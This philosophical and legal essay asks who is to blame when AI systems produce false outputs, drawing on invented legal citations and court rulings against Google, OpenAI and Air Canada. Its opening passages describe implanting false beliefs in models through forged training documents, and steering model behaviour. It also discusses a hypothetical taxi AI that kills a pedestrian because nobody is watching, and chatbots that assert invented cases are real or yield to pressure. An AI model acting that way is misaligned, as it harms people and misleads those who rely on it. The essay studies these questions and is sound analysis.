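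Implanting a falsehood worked worst when the claim was absurd. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as the error when researchers asked it to find the mistake in a passage stating it. Slocum and colleagues also designed probes to catch implanted falsehoods, which detected most of them but not the most plausible ones. The researchers warn that this doesn't prove the model disbelieved the detected falsehoods, since the probes may have picked up oddities in the invented documents.

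A model that concludes from 40,000 consistent, forged documents that cakes bake at 450°F is closer to the child in Nguyen's echo chamber, whose parents and teachers have all misled her, than to the guest who drank the drugged orange juice. Someone else secretly caused the guest's false belief too, but the drug affected how she handled evidence, while the forged documents were the model's evidence. The model's resistance to correction also looks like a delusion, although a delusion like the husband's usually starts from an illness rather than from forged documents.

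*Steering* is a better match for the drug. Researchers change a model's activations while it is working, without giving it new information. When Anthropic's researchers switched on the features for a known answer in the question about Michael Batkin, the model stopped saying that it didn't know and named a sport, apparently at random (in one case, chess). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a more general technique called *persona vectors*. Researchers find a direction in the activations that goes with a trait, such as flattery or a tendency to make things up. Pushing the activations along that direction strengthens the trait, and pushing them the other way weakens it.

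Steering, like a drug, bypasses the evidence, and its effect ends when the researchers turn it off. But after the drug wears off, the guest can look back, see that nobody was attacking her and be horrified by what she did. A steered model usually has no such change of view. It may have had no opinion about Batkin's sport before the steering, and afterward it can disown its answer only if someone shows it the conversation.

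### Why "hallucination" is a disputed word

Frank, the former amphetamine user, hallucinates when he hears threatening voices that aren't there. A chatbot that invents a court decision doesn't seem to see or hear it. Kalai and colleagues use the word "hallucination" because it is standard in their field, but they say this kind of error "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience". Some researchers prefer *confabulation*, which describes how some patients with memory loss fill the gaps with invented memories without meaning to deceive anyone. This term fits the birthday guesses better, but it still suggests that the speaker believes what he says. Some philosophers prefer to say that chatbots "bullshit", because they think the systems produce text with no concern for whether it is true.

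Researchers also disagree about which outputs count as hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues use the word for plausible falsehoods, while others use it for statements that have no basis in the training documents or the prompt. The model that Slocum and colleagues trained outputs the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F. Because 40,000 of its training documents support that claim, it is a hallucination only under the first definition. Ren and colleagues also distinguish hallucinations from lies, which require the model to believe something other than what it states.

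The word used for an AI system's false statement can affect whom people blame. "Hallucination" makes it sound like a symptom, which people don't usually blame on anyone. "Lie" accuses the system of contradicting a belief before anyone has shown that it had one. "False output" avoids both suggestions but doesn't explain what went wrong. The lawyer would need to know whether his chatbot had no information about the case, had information it didn't use in its answer, or produced a precedent because he had pressed it for one.

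## Can an AI system be to blame for a false output?

When the lawyer learns that no court made the decision his chatbot cited, he might complain that the answer was bad because a decent chatbot would have replied that it knew of no such case. He might also blame the chatbot. We need only a standard that AI systems can meet to judge the answer, but to blame the chatbot we must also show that it is the kind of thing that can deserve blame. A person's belief can also fall short of a standard without the person deserving blame, as in the case of the husband who believes that a double has replaced his wife.

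### Negligent falsehoods

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes a standard under which an AI system's statement is a *negligent falsehood* if it is unacceptably likely to be false and it should have been feasible for an AI system to recognise this. The standard uses likelihood because the people who check a statement don't always know whether it is true. The acceptable risk depends on the context. Even a statement that is probably true can fail the standard if its wording conveys far more confidence than it deserves.

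To decide what was feasible, they would consider the information the system had, how well AI systems of its time could understand the subject, and how much care the subject calls for. The relevant information includes anything the system could easily have looked up, but not what became known afterwards.

Evaluators can find out what AI of the time could do by putting other systems in the same situation. In an example from Evans and colleagues, an AI system that sells hats claims that its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one kind. The claim is negligent if almost all similar systems would have given a more truthful answer, including "I don't know". This comparison fails if every system in the business has the same incentive to exaggerate, so Evans and colleagues also suggest scoring each statement for accuracy from 0 to 1. A statement is negligent if both the evaluators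 and a set of benchmark AI systems score it below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the evaluators give the invented court case 0.01. The statement is negligent if the benchmark systems give it 0.1, but not if they give it 0.6, because AI systems of the time could not then have been expected to recognise that it was false.

Comparing systems also gives some protection against hindsight bias. We can put the lawyer's question to other chatbots without telling them what happened, much as we could show the patient's notes to doctors who don't know that he died.

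The standard does not depend on how capable the particular system was, since otherwise a company could escape criticism by releasing a weak one. A crude chatbot's falsehood can therefore be negligent even if the chatbot could not have avoided it. The standard resembles Goldberg's "should have known", which depends on what others are entitled to expect of a person rather than on what she could do, and failing to meet either one is not enough to justify reproach.

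The standard also applies regardless of why the system produced the statement. A standard that instead required honesty, meaning that a system states only what it believes, would be hard to enforce, because it is often unclear what an AI system believes, if anything, and a developer could evade the rule by building a system that nobody can interpret. Evans and colleagues also worry that if training rewards both honesty and a convenient falsehood, the system may come to believe the falsehood. Clifford's shipowner came to believe a convenient falsehood in much the same way, and by the day the ship sailed he would have passed an honesty test, although his sincerity did not protect the passengers.

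A drawback of leaving out the motive is that a random slip counts the same as a falsehood that training has encouraged because users like hearing it. Evans and colleagues accept that later standards might distinguish the two.

### The invented court case

A chatbot without a search tool may have had no information about whether the case existed, but that doesn't excuse the citation, because nothing supported it either. Evans and colleagues expect only that a system has some grasp of what it doesn't know. It can decline to answer or say that it is unsure, which makes any error much less serious. The confident citation was therefore negligent if most chatbots of its time would have declined or expressed doubt, but not if none of them could tell a real case from an invented one. This means a citation that was acceptable from an early model might be negligent from a later one.

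A search tool gives the chatbot access to more information. If it never searched, or found nothing and cited the case anyway, it is hard to see how the answer could avoid being negligent. But the search might turn up a false report of the case on a website. Evans and colleagues would not call the answer negligent if there were good reasons to trust the source. If another AI system wrote the report, that system may have produced the negligent falsehood.

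| What happened | Was the citation a negligent falsehood? |
|---|---|
| No search tool, and most chatbots of the time would have admitted they didn't know | Yes |
| No search tool, and no chatbot of the time could have recognised the problem | No |
| A search tool that the chatbot didn't use, or whose empty results it ignored | Almost certainly |
| A search that found the case on a website there was good reason to trust | No |

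These verdicts hold even if the lawyer pressed for a precedent until he got one, because the standard doesn't depend on the motive. His pressing may still affect his share of the responsibility.

### Could a chatbot show a lack of good will?

A negligent falsehood is a defect in an output. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, argue that some AI systems can also be to blame, in a limited sense called *attributability*. An agent is to blame in this sense if its conduct makes it fitting to ascribe a bad quality to it, such as cruelty, and to disapprove of what it did. This doesn't by itself make resentment or punishment fitting.

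Altehenger and colleagues' main example is Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose only goal on the road is profit. One night it detects a man lying in a narrow lane. Stopping would take time, the passengers aren't looking, and nobody else is there to see, so Tesber runs him over. A human driver who did this for the same reasons would be ruthless, and Altehenger and colleagues think Tesber is too.

They rely on Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's theory of quality of will, which says an agent is to blame for something it does if it does it because it wants something bad for its own sake, or because it doesn't want something good for its own sake. Tesber has no desire to avoid killing people. They argue that Tesber can have desires, because on most theories a desire is a tendency to pursue a goal, or a state of a system that learns from rewards. On a theory that ties desire to feelings of pleasure,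 they think the question is still open.

A missing desire explains an action only if the agent could easily have had that desire. Similarly, crops can fail because it didn't rain, but not because aliens didn't make every creature on Earth immortal, even though that would have saved the crops. Tesber meets this condition because its designers could easily have given it a desire not to kill. Toddlers aren't to blame on Altehenger and colleagues' account because they could not easily have acquired that desire.

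This is a strange reason to blame Tesber and not the toddler. If engineers could easily have made the taxi care about pedestrians, that seems to be mainly a reason to blame the engineers. Altehenger and colleagues can reply that the engineers may also be to blame, but they still need to explain why a flaw becomes more blameworthy when someone else could easily have fixed it.

The argument is also harder to apply to the chatbot. Arpaly and Schroeder count a desire to tell the truth among the good desires an agent can lack, so a chatbot that invented a case because it lacked this desire would be to blame. But many false outputs, such as DeepSeek-V3's miscounts of letters, have other explanations. A system designed to care about truth could still produce a false output, much as Alessandra forgot her dog though she was fond of it.

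Even when indifference explains a false output, it supports only the charge that the chatbot doesn't care whether its answer is true, which is different from the charge that it should have known better. Careless people are a problem for quality-of-will theories for the same reason.

### Is it bullshit?

Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that the problem with ChatGPT's outputs is indifference to the truth, and that we should call them *bullshit*. They take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish *soft* bullshit, which requires only this lack of concern, from *hard* bullshit, which also requires an attempt to mislead people about what one is doing. They think ChatGPT produces at least the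 soft kind, and the hard kind too if it has intentions.

Their label has an advantage over "hallucination", which suggests that a system normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it. The same process produces both true and false citations. The label fits the three different birthdays DeepSeek gave for Adam Kalai very well. It fits less well when a model gives the same true answer to several neutral questions and contradicts it only under pressure, since that model's answers normally follow the truth. Developers also train models to make fewer false statements, so the models' outputs are not simply whatever sounds plausible.

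Calling an output soft bullshit doesn't show that anyone is to blame for it. A man who bullshits at a job interview is at fault because he is able to care about the truth and ought to. A random number generator has no concern for truth either, but nobody blames it. To conclude from the label that the chatbot is to blame, we would need to add something like the theory that Altehenger and colleagues apply to Tesber.

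### Would blaming it do any good?

We could instead ask whether blaming an AI system has any point. Altehenger and Menges, in *The point of blaming AI systems*, go through the purposes that blame serves among people and ask which it could also serve when directed at a machine. It probably could not serve as retribution, because blame is unlikely to hurt an AI system, and they doubt that retribution is worth having anyway. Blame might still change the system's future behaviour if engineers or a learning process used people's complaints to adjust it.

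Altehenger and Menges think several other purposes of blame don't depend on the target at all. People still discuss the wrongs of American slaveholders, who can no longer explain themselves or apologise, and these discussions help the living to think about right and wrong. People who blame a self-driving car for putting speed before pedestrians can protest against its priorities and show one another what they value. They can also change how they deal with an AI system. If it draws up careless staff plans, its users may stop relying on it, just as an employer may give a careless butler's planning job to someone else. Altehenger and Menges conclude that we have a reason to blame AI systems, though other reasons may outweigh it.

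The staff plans are the weakest part of this argument, because people can lose trust in someone without blaming them, as Heil's example of the senile mother showed. The comparison with slaveholders doesn't help much either. People condemn slaveholders because they did wrong as responsible human beings, which doesn't show that condemnation makes sense when there may be no such wrongdoer. We can also protest against a car's priorities by criticising the company that chose them.

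A sceptic could accept all these benefits and still say that the machine doesn't deserve blame. Altehenger and Menges answer that undeserved blame is wrong mainly because it hurts the person who receives it, a reason that doesn't apply if the target can't be hurt. But in their later paper with Schulte they acknowledge another objection, that undeserved blame is unfitting, like laughing at a joke that isn't funny. They also agree that blaming the machine may let its designers or the company off too easily. This is a serious drawback for the lawyer, who may feel that sending the chatbot an angry message does something about the problem when the company never reads it.

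### Can a machine answer for a claim?

When a colleague tells the lawyer that a precedent exists, he can ask her how she knows and hold her to what she said. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that he can't do this with a chatbot, so its outputs aren't testimony. They build on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who held that asserting something commits the speaker to defending it with reasons and behaving accordingly. On this view, a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but doesn't grab her favourite toy and run hasn't really asserted it. If machines can't be responsible for what they do, they can't take on such commitments, so they can't assert anything.

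Another of Brandom's examples is a parrot trained to squawk "That is red" whenever it sees something red. If the parrot is reliable, we can infer that there is something red nearby, as we would from an instrument. But the parrot hasn't vouched for anything. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like these squawks, and give us no reason to believe anything unless a person vouches for them. That person can't pass the responsibility back to the machine.

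This describes the lawyer's position well. If he puts the citation in a court filing, he is vouching for it, and the judge will want his reasons, not the chatbot's. But the claim that an output is worthless until someone vouches for it may go too far. If the lawyer has checked a thousand of the chatbot's citations and found 990 correct, the next one is some evidence that the case exists. Sparrow and Flenady can reply that he is then relying on his own checks, but the same would be true if he trusted a colleague for that reason.

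Their paper can't settle whether the chatbot is to blame, because its argument about testimony starts from the premise that machines can't be responsible. They defend this premise separately, arguing that to hold something responsible, we must be able to imagine it feeling remorse and suffering punishment, and ourselves feeling remorse for having blamed it unjustly. We learn to tell real remorse from mere annoyance by people's faces, voices and movements, and a machine has no body in which we could see the difference. They admit that this account is controversial, but it explains why a chatbot's apology is unconvincing, since the same words appear whether or not anything in the system corresponds to regret.

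### Does accepting a correction show that it responds to reasons?

Suppose the lawyer tells the chatbot that he has searched every legal database and the case isn't there. The chatbot apologises and withdraws the citation. In this respect it looks more like the shipowner than the husband.

But the lawyer might also insist, wrongly, that a genuine case doesn't exist. If the chatbot withdraws that citation too, it may be giving way whenever a user objects. To test whether it has anything like the reasons-responsiveness that McHugh requires, we would have to change the evidence while keeping the lawyer equally insistent, and see whether the answers follow the evidence. Evans and colleagues suggest a related test for truthful systems, in which we follow up a false answer with further questions and contrary evidence and check whether the system corrects its mistake or defends it.

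A system could pass on one subject and fail on another, as people do. For example, the model that Slocum and colleagues trained on forged documents would probably fail on the temperature for baking cakes.

*Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) uses a broader test by Christian List and Philip Pettit, under which an agent can be held responsible if it faces a choice that matters morally, can understand and judge the options, and has enough control to choose between them. Dai grants that a language model arguably meets all three conditions when it produces text, but doubts that it meets the control condition for many kinds of harm, because a system can represent one action as better and still be unable to take it. Control is less of an obstacle for a false citation, because the chatbot only has to output "I don't know", which it does in answer to other questions.

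Some future system might therefore pass these tests for legal citations, and some present systems might already pass parts of them. A system that passed them all would lack the husband's particular excuse. But Rettler thinks blame also requires the ability to step back from one's reasons and admit to having believed badly. A model that writes out its reasoning can check its own answer, which looks a little like stepping back, but it doesn't obviously accept the criticism as applying to itself. Unless someone stores the correction or retrains the model, the next lawyer who asks may get the same invented case.

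Forgetting does not by itself rule out blame. A man with severe amnesia could still be at fault for a careless remark as he makes it. But forgetting removes much of the point of reproaching the chatbot, since the reproach has no lasting effect on it.

### Can a fault of training be its own?

The chatbot didn't choose its training documents or the tests that rewarded guessing. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that robots can't be responsible because engineers gave them their goals and values, which makes them like people who have been manipulated. Altehenger and colleagues reply that a ruthless man is still ruthless even if evil neuroscientists made him so, though his history may make it unfair to punish him.

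The reply works for the thin kind of blame they defend. A bridge's weakness also belongs to the bridge, whoever designed it, but nobody thinks the bridge should have done better. For a stronger kind of blame, we need to know what the system could have done about its fault. Jeff, who became a jerk at fifteen, has had years to notice how people react to him. A chatbot normally has no comparable chance to work on its character between conversations.

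The theories of ignorance discussed earlier have different implications here. Volitionists would look for an earlier moment when the system knowingly neglected to inform itself, and there is no such moment in training. Sher might trace the mistake to the traits that make the system what it is, though he was writing about people. Some of the models that Simhi and colleagues studied seem to have had the ability and opportunity that Rudy requires, but it is hard to say what could give a chatbot, rather than its makers, an obligation to remember.

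It also matters when the fault arose. Training a new model is more like an upbringing than like the drug in the guest's juice, because the drug disturbed ordinary judgement that the guest already had, and a new model has none to disturb. If someone later steers a finished model, or secretly trains it on forged documents, the resulting fault is much less clearly the model's own.

### Does blame require consciousness?

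According to Altehenger and colleagues, the philosopher Carissa Véliz holds that algorithms lack agency, desires and a quality of will because they can't feel pleasure or pain. Altehenger and colleagues reject this view but don't argue against it at length. Whether an AI system must have feelings to be blamed depends on the kind of blame. If blaming someone means thinking that he deserves to suffer, the target must be able to suffer. But it is much less clear why feelings should matter if blame means ascribing a fault and disapproving, since people blame ferry companies after an accident without supposing that a company feels anything.

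The people who run a ferry company, however, can feel ashamed and change its rules as a result. Altehenger and Menges don't think it matters that companies consist of human beings, but it seems to matter quite a lot to passengers, who want somebody at the company to understand what it did to them. People who say "you should have known better" usually want that kind of understanding. If understanding a wrong requires feeling something about it, the reproach requires a conscious target.

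Altehenger and Menges think present AI systems plausibly lack conscious experience. But nobody has settled which physical or functional features produce it, so an argument against blaming AI systems that rests only on its absence could become uncertain as systems change. An argument based on what present systems observably lack, such as any lasting response to criticism, is safer.

### Excused, exempt or outside the practice?

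When we excuse the guest, we still hold her responsible for what she does the next morning. Excusing the chatbot in this sense would mean thinking it is to blame for its other mistakes. Even when a forged website misled it, it is more accurate to say that its answer wasn't negligent than to excuse the chatbot.

At the other extreme, we might say that chatbots, like thermometers, can't be blamed for anything. Sparrow and Flenady's comparison with measuring instruments suggests this view. But unlike a thermometer, a chatbot can sometimes change its answer for good reasons, such as a sound objection. It may also give the right answer in one setting and not in another, so "it could have got this right" is a meaningful criticism.

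Present AI systems therefore seem best described as *exempt*, if we count them as agents at all. Like small children, they have some of the capacities that responsibility requires and lack others. Children usually acquire the missing capacities as they grow up, but it is uncertain whether AI systems ever will. Calling them exempt at least leaves that possibility open, and it is compatible with holding a chatbot's answers to a high standard. The lawyer can fairly call the citation negligent without reproaching the chatbot for it.

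### How people blame robots

Ordinary judgements don't follow this distinction closely. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave 513 Americans a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company, or a robot that could make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. In some, a dry season made many people ill, while in others heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered. Each person read one of the twelve versions and rated from 1 to 7 how wrong Jarvis's action was and how much blame he deserved.

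What Jarvis knew affected blame more than whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. The effect sizes were 0.22 for knowledge and 0.04 for the kind of agent (partial eta squared, the measure Nobes and Martin used for Cynthia and the leaves). The kind of agent made no clear difference to how wrong people thought the action was. People were also as willing to say that the robot "knew" about the pollution as that the human did, even when they could choose a more cautious phrase such as "had information".

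The robot did get less blame than the human or the company when people fell ill. More surprisingly, it got less blame when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer call this the *inverse outcome effect*. They warn that if engineers trained robots on people's judgments of blame, the robots could learn to prefer the more harmful results.

The evidence for that warning is thin. Only about 43 people read each version, and the difference was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it was ignorant (p = 0.078). The experiment also used a single story, which referred to the robot, Jarvis, as "he" and stated what he knew. The story didn't specify whether an ignorant Jarvis could have found out about the pollution, so the experiment is a much better test of blame for knowingly causing harm than of blame for failing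 to know. Polluting groundwater is also very different from producing a false output, such as an invented court case.

Other researchers have found that people blame robots more than humans for certain decisions with bad consequences, but Stuart and Kneer could not confirm this. How much people blame a machine may therefore depend heavily on the story they are told. Stuart and Kneer's preferred explanation for the inverse outcome effect, if it is real, is that people who hear of serious harm become reluctant to blame a robot and start looking for the human who is really responsible.

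## Who else should have known: the developer, the deployer or the user?

Several people or companies may be responsible for a machine's mistake, even though none of them made it themselves, and each can blame the others. When the lawyer's chatbot invents a court decision, the *developer* is the company that built and trained the model. The *deployer*, which may be a different company, offers it to the public for some purpose, such as legal research. The *user* is the lawyer, who asked for a precedent and relied on the answer.

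### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*. We usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because they control it and can predict its behaviour. Matthias thought that nobody has enough control over a machine that changes its behaviour as it learns. Applied to the chatbot, the argument runs like this:

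1. A person is responsible for a false output only if he could have foreseen and controlled it.
2. Nobody could have foreseen or controlled this particular citation.
3. The chatbot can't be responsible for it either.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible for it.

Matthias thought that we must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept the gap.

The first premise requires too much. A restaurant that leaves chicken out overnight can't foresee which customer will fall ill, but it is still to blame when one does. Similarly, the developer could have foreseen that its model would invent some cases, even though it couldn't have foreseen the name of this one. Kalai and colleagues can estimate how often a newly trained model will be wrong about facts that rarely appear in its training data. The developer also has some control over the error rate, since it decides how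 to train and test the model and whether to give it a search tool.

Several people can also be fully responsible at once, like the winning voters in Chockler and Halpern's example of a close election. Even if the lawyer should have looked the case up, the developer may also have failed to do something it should have done. With so many people involved, it may be hard to find out who was careless, but that doesn't mean nobody was.

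There may still be a few cases in which neither the developer, the deployer nor the user should have known better. Suppose the developer tested its model thoroughly, the deployer connected it to a good legal database, and the lawyer looked the case up, but a forger had planted the case in the database and every other source the lawyer could reasonably have used. Nobody but the forger is to blame. This can also happen when no machine is involved. Courts may still have to decide who bears the loss, but that is a different question from who should have known, and a ruling that a company is liable may settle only who bears the loss.

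### Google and the two publishers

The difference matters in a German case about *AI Overviews*, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), someone searched on 20 January 2026 for the name of a publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and said that the business was known for dubious practices. It also said that the publisher lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge and changed its name to avoid being traced. Six days later, another overview said that the publisher billed people for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that many of them could not remember.

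The model had apparently mixed up the publisher with other companies. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning about one of those companies, but the warning didn't mention the publisher. The publisher and its subsidiary complained on 2 February by letter and email. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address, so they used its online form. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text, and two weeks later Google asked them for more information.

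Google argued that it was only running a search engine. Under earlier German rulings, a search engine operator has to act only after being told about an obvious violation of the law. Google also said that users could see from the links that the overview summarised other people's websites. At the hearing, its lawyers added that users know they can't blindly trust AI-generated information and have to check it.

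The regional court in Munich rejected these arguments on 28 May. It held that the overview was Google's own statement because the overview answered the question in its own words, arranged the answer under its own headings and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Google had introduced the system, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

The earlier rulings had protected search engines for two reasons, and the court thought neither applied to Google's summary. The first was that people need search results to find their way around the internet, but they can do without a summary of those results. The second was that a search engine can't investigate every website it lists, but Google could compare its own summary with the pages behind it.

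The court accepted that users might be able to check the links, but compared these users with people who read only the front page of a newspaper. A publisher is liable for a false headline that makes sense by itself, even if a reader could have found the truth by reading further. The overview also made sense by itself, and it gave no sign that it might be unreliable. The court added that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check all its links.

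Checking the links might not have helped users much anyway. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the start-up Oumi, which found that 91 per cent of the overviews' answers were correct, but that the linked pages did not support 56 per cent of those correct answers. An answer without support in the linked pages was therefore often still true.

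The court also worried that victims would have no one to sue. The owners of the linked websites had never made the false claims. If Google had to remove only obvious falsehoods, nobody would have to answer for a damaging claim that took some work to disprove.

Google had pointed to real complaints from the publisher's customers, but the court found that these were about poor service, not about subscriptions people hadn't knowingly taken out. It granted most of the injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. In June Google said it would appeal (Reuters, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, 2026).

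The court ordered Google to stop, and noted that an injunction under German law doesn't depend on fault. So strictly speaking, it did not find that Google should have known better. It even observed that the overview's opinion of the publisher came from an algorithm and was not a conviction that any person had formed. Google had to answer for the claim even if nobody at the company had believed or read it.

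One part of the judgment comes closer to a finding of fault. The court left open whether Google might have to check an overview only after a complaint, since the publishers had complained. It said that Google could then have compared the text with its sources but had not. Before 2 February, Google could say that it did not know what its system was generating about this publisher. After that date, it was more like the shipowner, who had a specific reason for doubt and an easy way to settle it.

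### Do other German courts agree?

Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, lists three other German rulings that point the same way on different legal grounds.

- In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that a false overview could break competition law. It dismissed the case, brought by a surgeon, because the summary turned out not to be false, as PPC Land explains.
- The same month, a Hamburg court applied *personality rights*, which protect a person's or organisation's reputation, to a chatbot's invention.
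- In May 2026, a higher court in Hamm relied on the law against unfair competition, and allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

The Hamburg court also issued an injunction against Google that month, over an overview that had invented harsh criticism from a company's customers. etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026) reports that the court required Google to react once the victim had shown specifically that a claim was false, rather than making it liable for every error. This standard of what a company should have known is easier to defend, because Google can be expected to read complaints but not every overview.

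A Berlin court seemed to disagree four days after the Munich ruling. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected to AI summaries that listed cheap imitations of its scents. The court said the search engine didn't control the content of the summaries and merely provided the technical means of presenting information from other websites. The law firm Grünecker prefers this view in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), partly because companies liable for every generated sentence may suppress too much.

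The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. The Berlin court was deciding whether the search engine had *used* the perfume company's trademarks in its own advertising, a narrower question than whether it had made a statement. The imitations existed, and there were websites that compared them with the originals. The perfume company had also said explicitly that it was not complaining about a failure to act after a warning. But the courts do differ about how much control a company has over its model's output, and the Berlin court's answer is hard to accept when the output contains a claim that appears on no website.

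German media regulators have agreed with the Munich ruling. In July 2026 they declared that AI answers are the provider's own content, and Google said it would appeal against their decision too, according to Reuters' *KI-Suche fällt unter deutsches Medienrecht* (2026).

### When the reader knew better

An American court gave much more weight to warnings and what the reader knew. In May 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that a gun-rights group had brought against officials in Washington State. When he pasted in parts of the complaint, ChatGPT summarised them accurately. When he gave it a link instead, it first said it couldn't open the link, then produced a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the group's money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl soon found that the accusation was false and never published it.

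Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost in May 2025. The judge gave several reasons, any of which might have been enough. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because ChatGPT had told him it couldn't open the link, OpenAI warned users about errors, and he had the real complaint. Walters also had no evidence that OpenAI had been careless, and he admitted that the output had not harmed him.

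Walters argued that it was careless to release a system that OpenAI knew would make false statements about people. The judge replied that this would make developers liable for every error, however careful they were. This is a fair point about negligence, since a known error rate doesn't by itself show that a company could have done better. But Walters might have had a stronger case if he had shown that other companies' chatbots rarely invented accusations in the same situation. Evans and colleagues propose this kind of comparison for identifying negligent falsehoods.

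The Georgia and Munich courts answered different questions. Walters wanted damages and had to prove fault, whereas the publishers wanted Google to stop and did not have to prove it. Riehl was also an unusually well-informed reader. In 2025 the solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google in Minnesota, saying that customers had cancelled contracts after an AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it. If the company is right, those customers, unlike Riehl, had no document in front of them that contradicted the overview.

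A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" gives a user some reason to be careful, but no way to know which answers to doubt. If a developer prints it under 100 answers and 9 are wrong, the user still has to check all 100 to find the mistakes. A warning is more useful when it is about a specific answer, like ChatGPT's message to Riehl that it couldn't open his link. A warning to the user does nothing for someone like the publisher, who never used the system and whose reputation depends on what other people believe.

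### An airline with two answers

The deployer is easiest to blame when it already has the right answer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on his ticket. He bought full-price tickets and applied within that time. Air Canada refused, because its actual policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that stated this policy.

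In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia found that Air Canada had been negligent. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It rejected what it took to be the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

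Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have followed the link, much as Google later argued in Munich. The tribunal answered that he had no reason to think one part of the airline's website was more accurate than another. But Air Canada wrote the policy, so it could have recognized the chatbot's answer as wrong without investigating. Testing the chatbot with a few common questions about fares would probably have revealed the error.

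The tribunal found that someone should have known, but we can learn little about the developer from its decision. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked or who had built it. If an outside company had supplied it and promised that it would follow Air Canada's policies, the airline might have its own complaint against that company. Moffatt would not have to care about that, because he was dealing with the airline.

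### Lawyers who file invented cases

Lawyers have the least excuse of all users. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline in New York over a knee injury from a metal serving cart. His lawyers filed a document citing several decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers said they couldn't find the decisions, and the judge ordered copies. The passenger's lawyers then filed texts that ChatGPT had also produced. The judge described the legal analysis in one of them as "gibberish". One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether that case was real, and it had replied that it was.

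In June 2023, the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but said that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. The lawyer who had done the research said he hadn't realised that ChatGPT could invent cases. That mistake was more plausible in early 2023 than it would be now, but it does not excuse him. He could have found out that the cases were false without knowing anything about AI, by looking them up and reading them, as he should have done if a trainee had handed him the list.

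The judge also found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they had consciously avoided signs that the cases were fake. At first they were like Clifford's agitators, who never investigated. Once the other side said it could not find the cases, the lawyers' ignorance looked more like the affected ignorance Moody-Adams describes.

The High Court in London dealt with two such cases together in *Ayinde* in June 2025. In one, a barrister in a housing dispute had cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI to write the document, and the court did not believe her explanation of where the cases came from. In the other, a solicitor had filed a document with 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. His client had done the research with AI tools, and the solicitor had not checked it. The court thought it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on his client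 for legal research.

The court referred both lawyers to their regulators. It said anyone who uses AI for legal research has a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. It also said written guidance was not enough, and those who run law firms and barristers' chambers must take practical steps to make sure lawyers follow it. A senior partner who has never used a chatbot can therefore be partly at fault when a junior lawyer cites a case that AI invented.

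Every consideration that made the doctor's ignorance of her journals hard to excuse also applies to these lawyers. The evidence was easy to get, since searching for a case takes minutes. They had a reason to look, because they were about to vouch for the citation to a judge. The stakes were high for their clients. Their role also entitles courts to expect that they have read what they cite, so even Goldberg's social account of "should have known" clearly implies that they should have known.

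Fines and publicity have not stopped the practice. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database of decisions about AI-invented material in court documents had passed 500 cases before the end of 2025. Many involve people representing themselves. They too ought to check, but they may not know how to search for a case or have access to a legal database, so it is harder to say they should have known better.

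The lawyer may not be the only one at fault. If a company had sold him the chatbot as a research tool that cites only real cases, it would have encouraged the trust that led to his mistake, and he could fairly blame it too. But that wouldn't fully excuse him to the judge, who had relied on him and not on the company.

### Liability without fault

A company can be liable for harm even if it wasn't careless. In the European Union, the new Product Liability Directive will extend this principle to more AI systems by counting software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was negligent.

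A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Like "should have known", this test depends on expectations, but they are about the product and not about what anyone at the company knew. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effects excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume them if the injured person shows they are likely. A manufacturer can't exclude its liability by contract, and a warning alone doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe.

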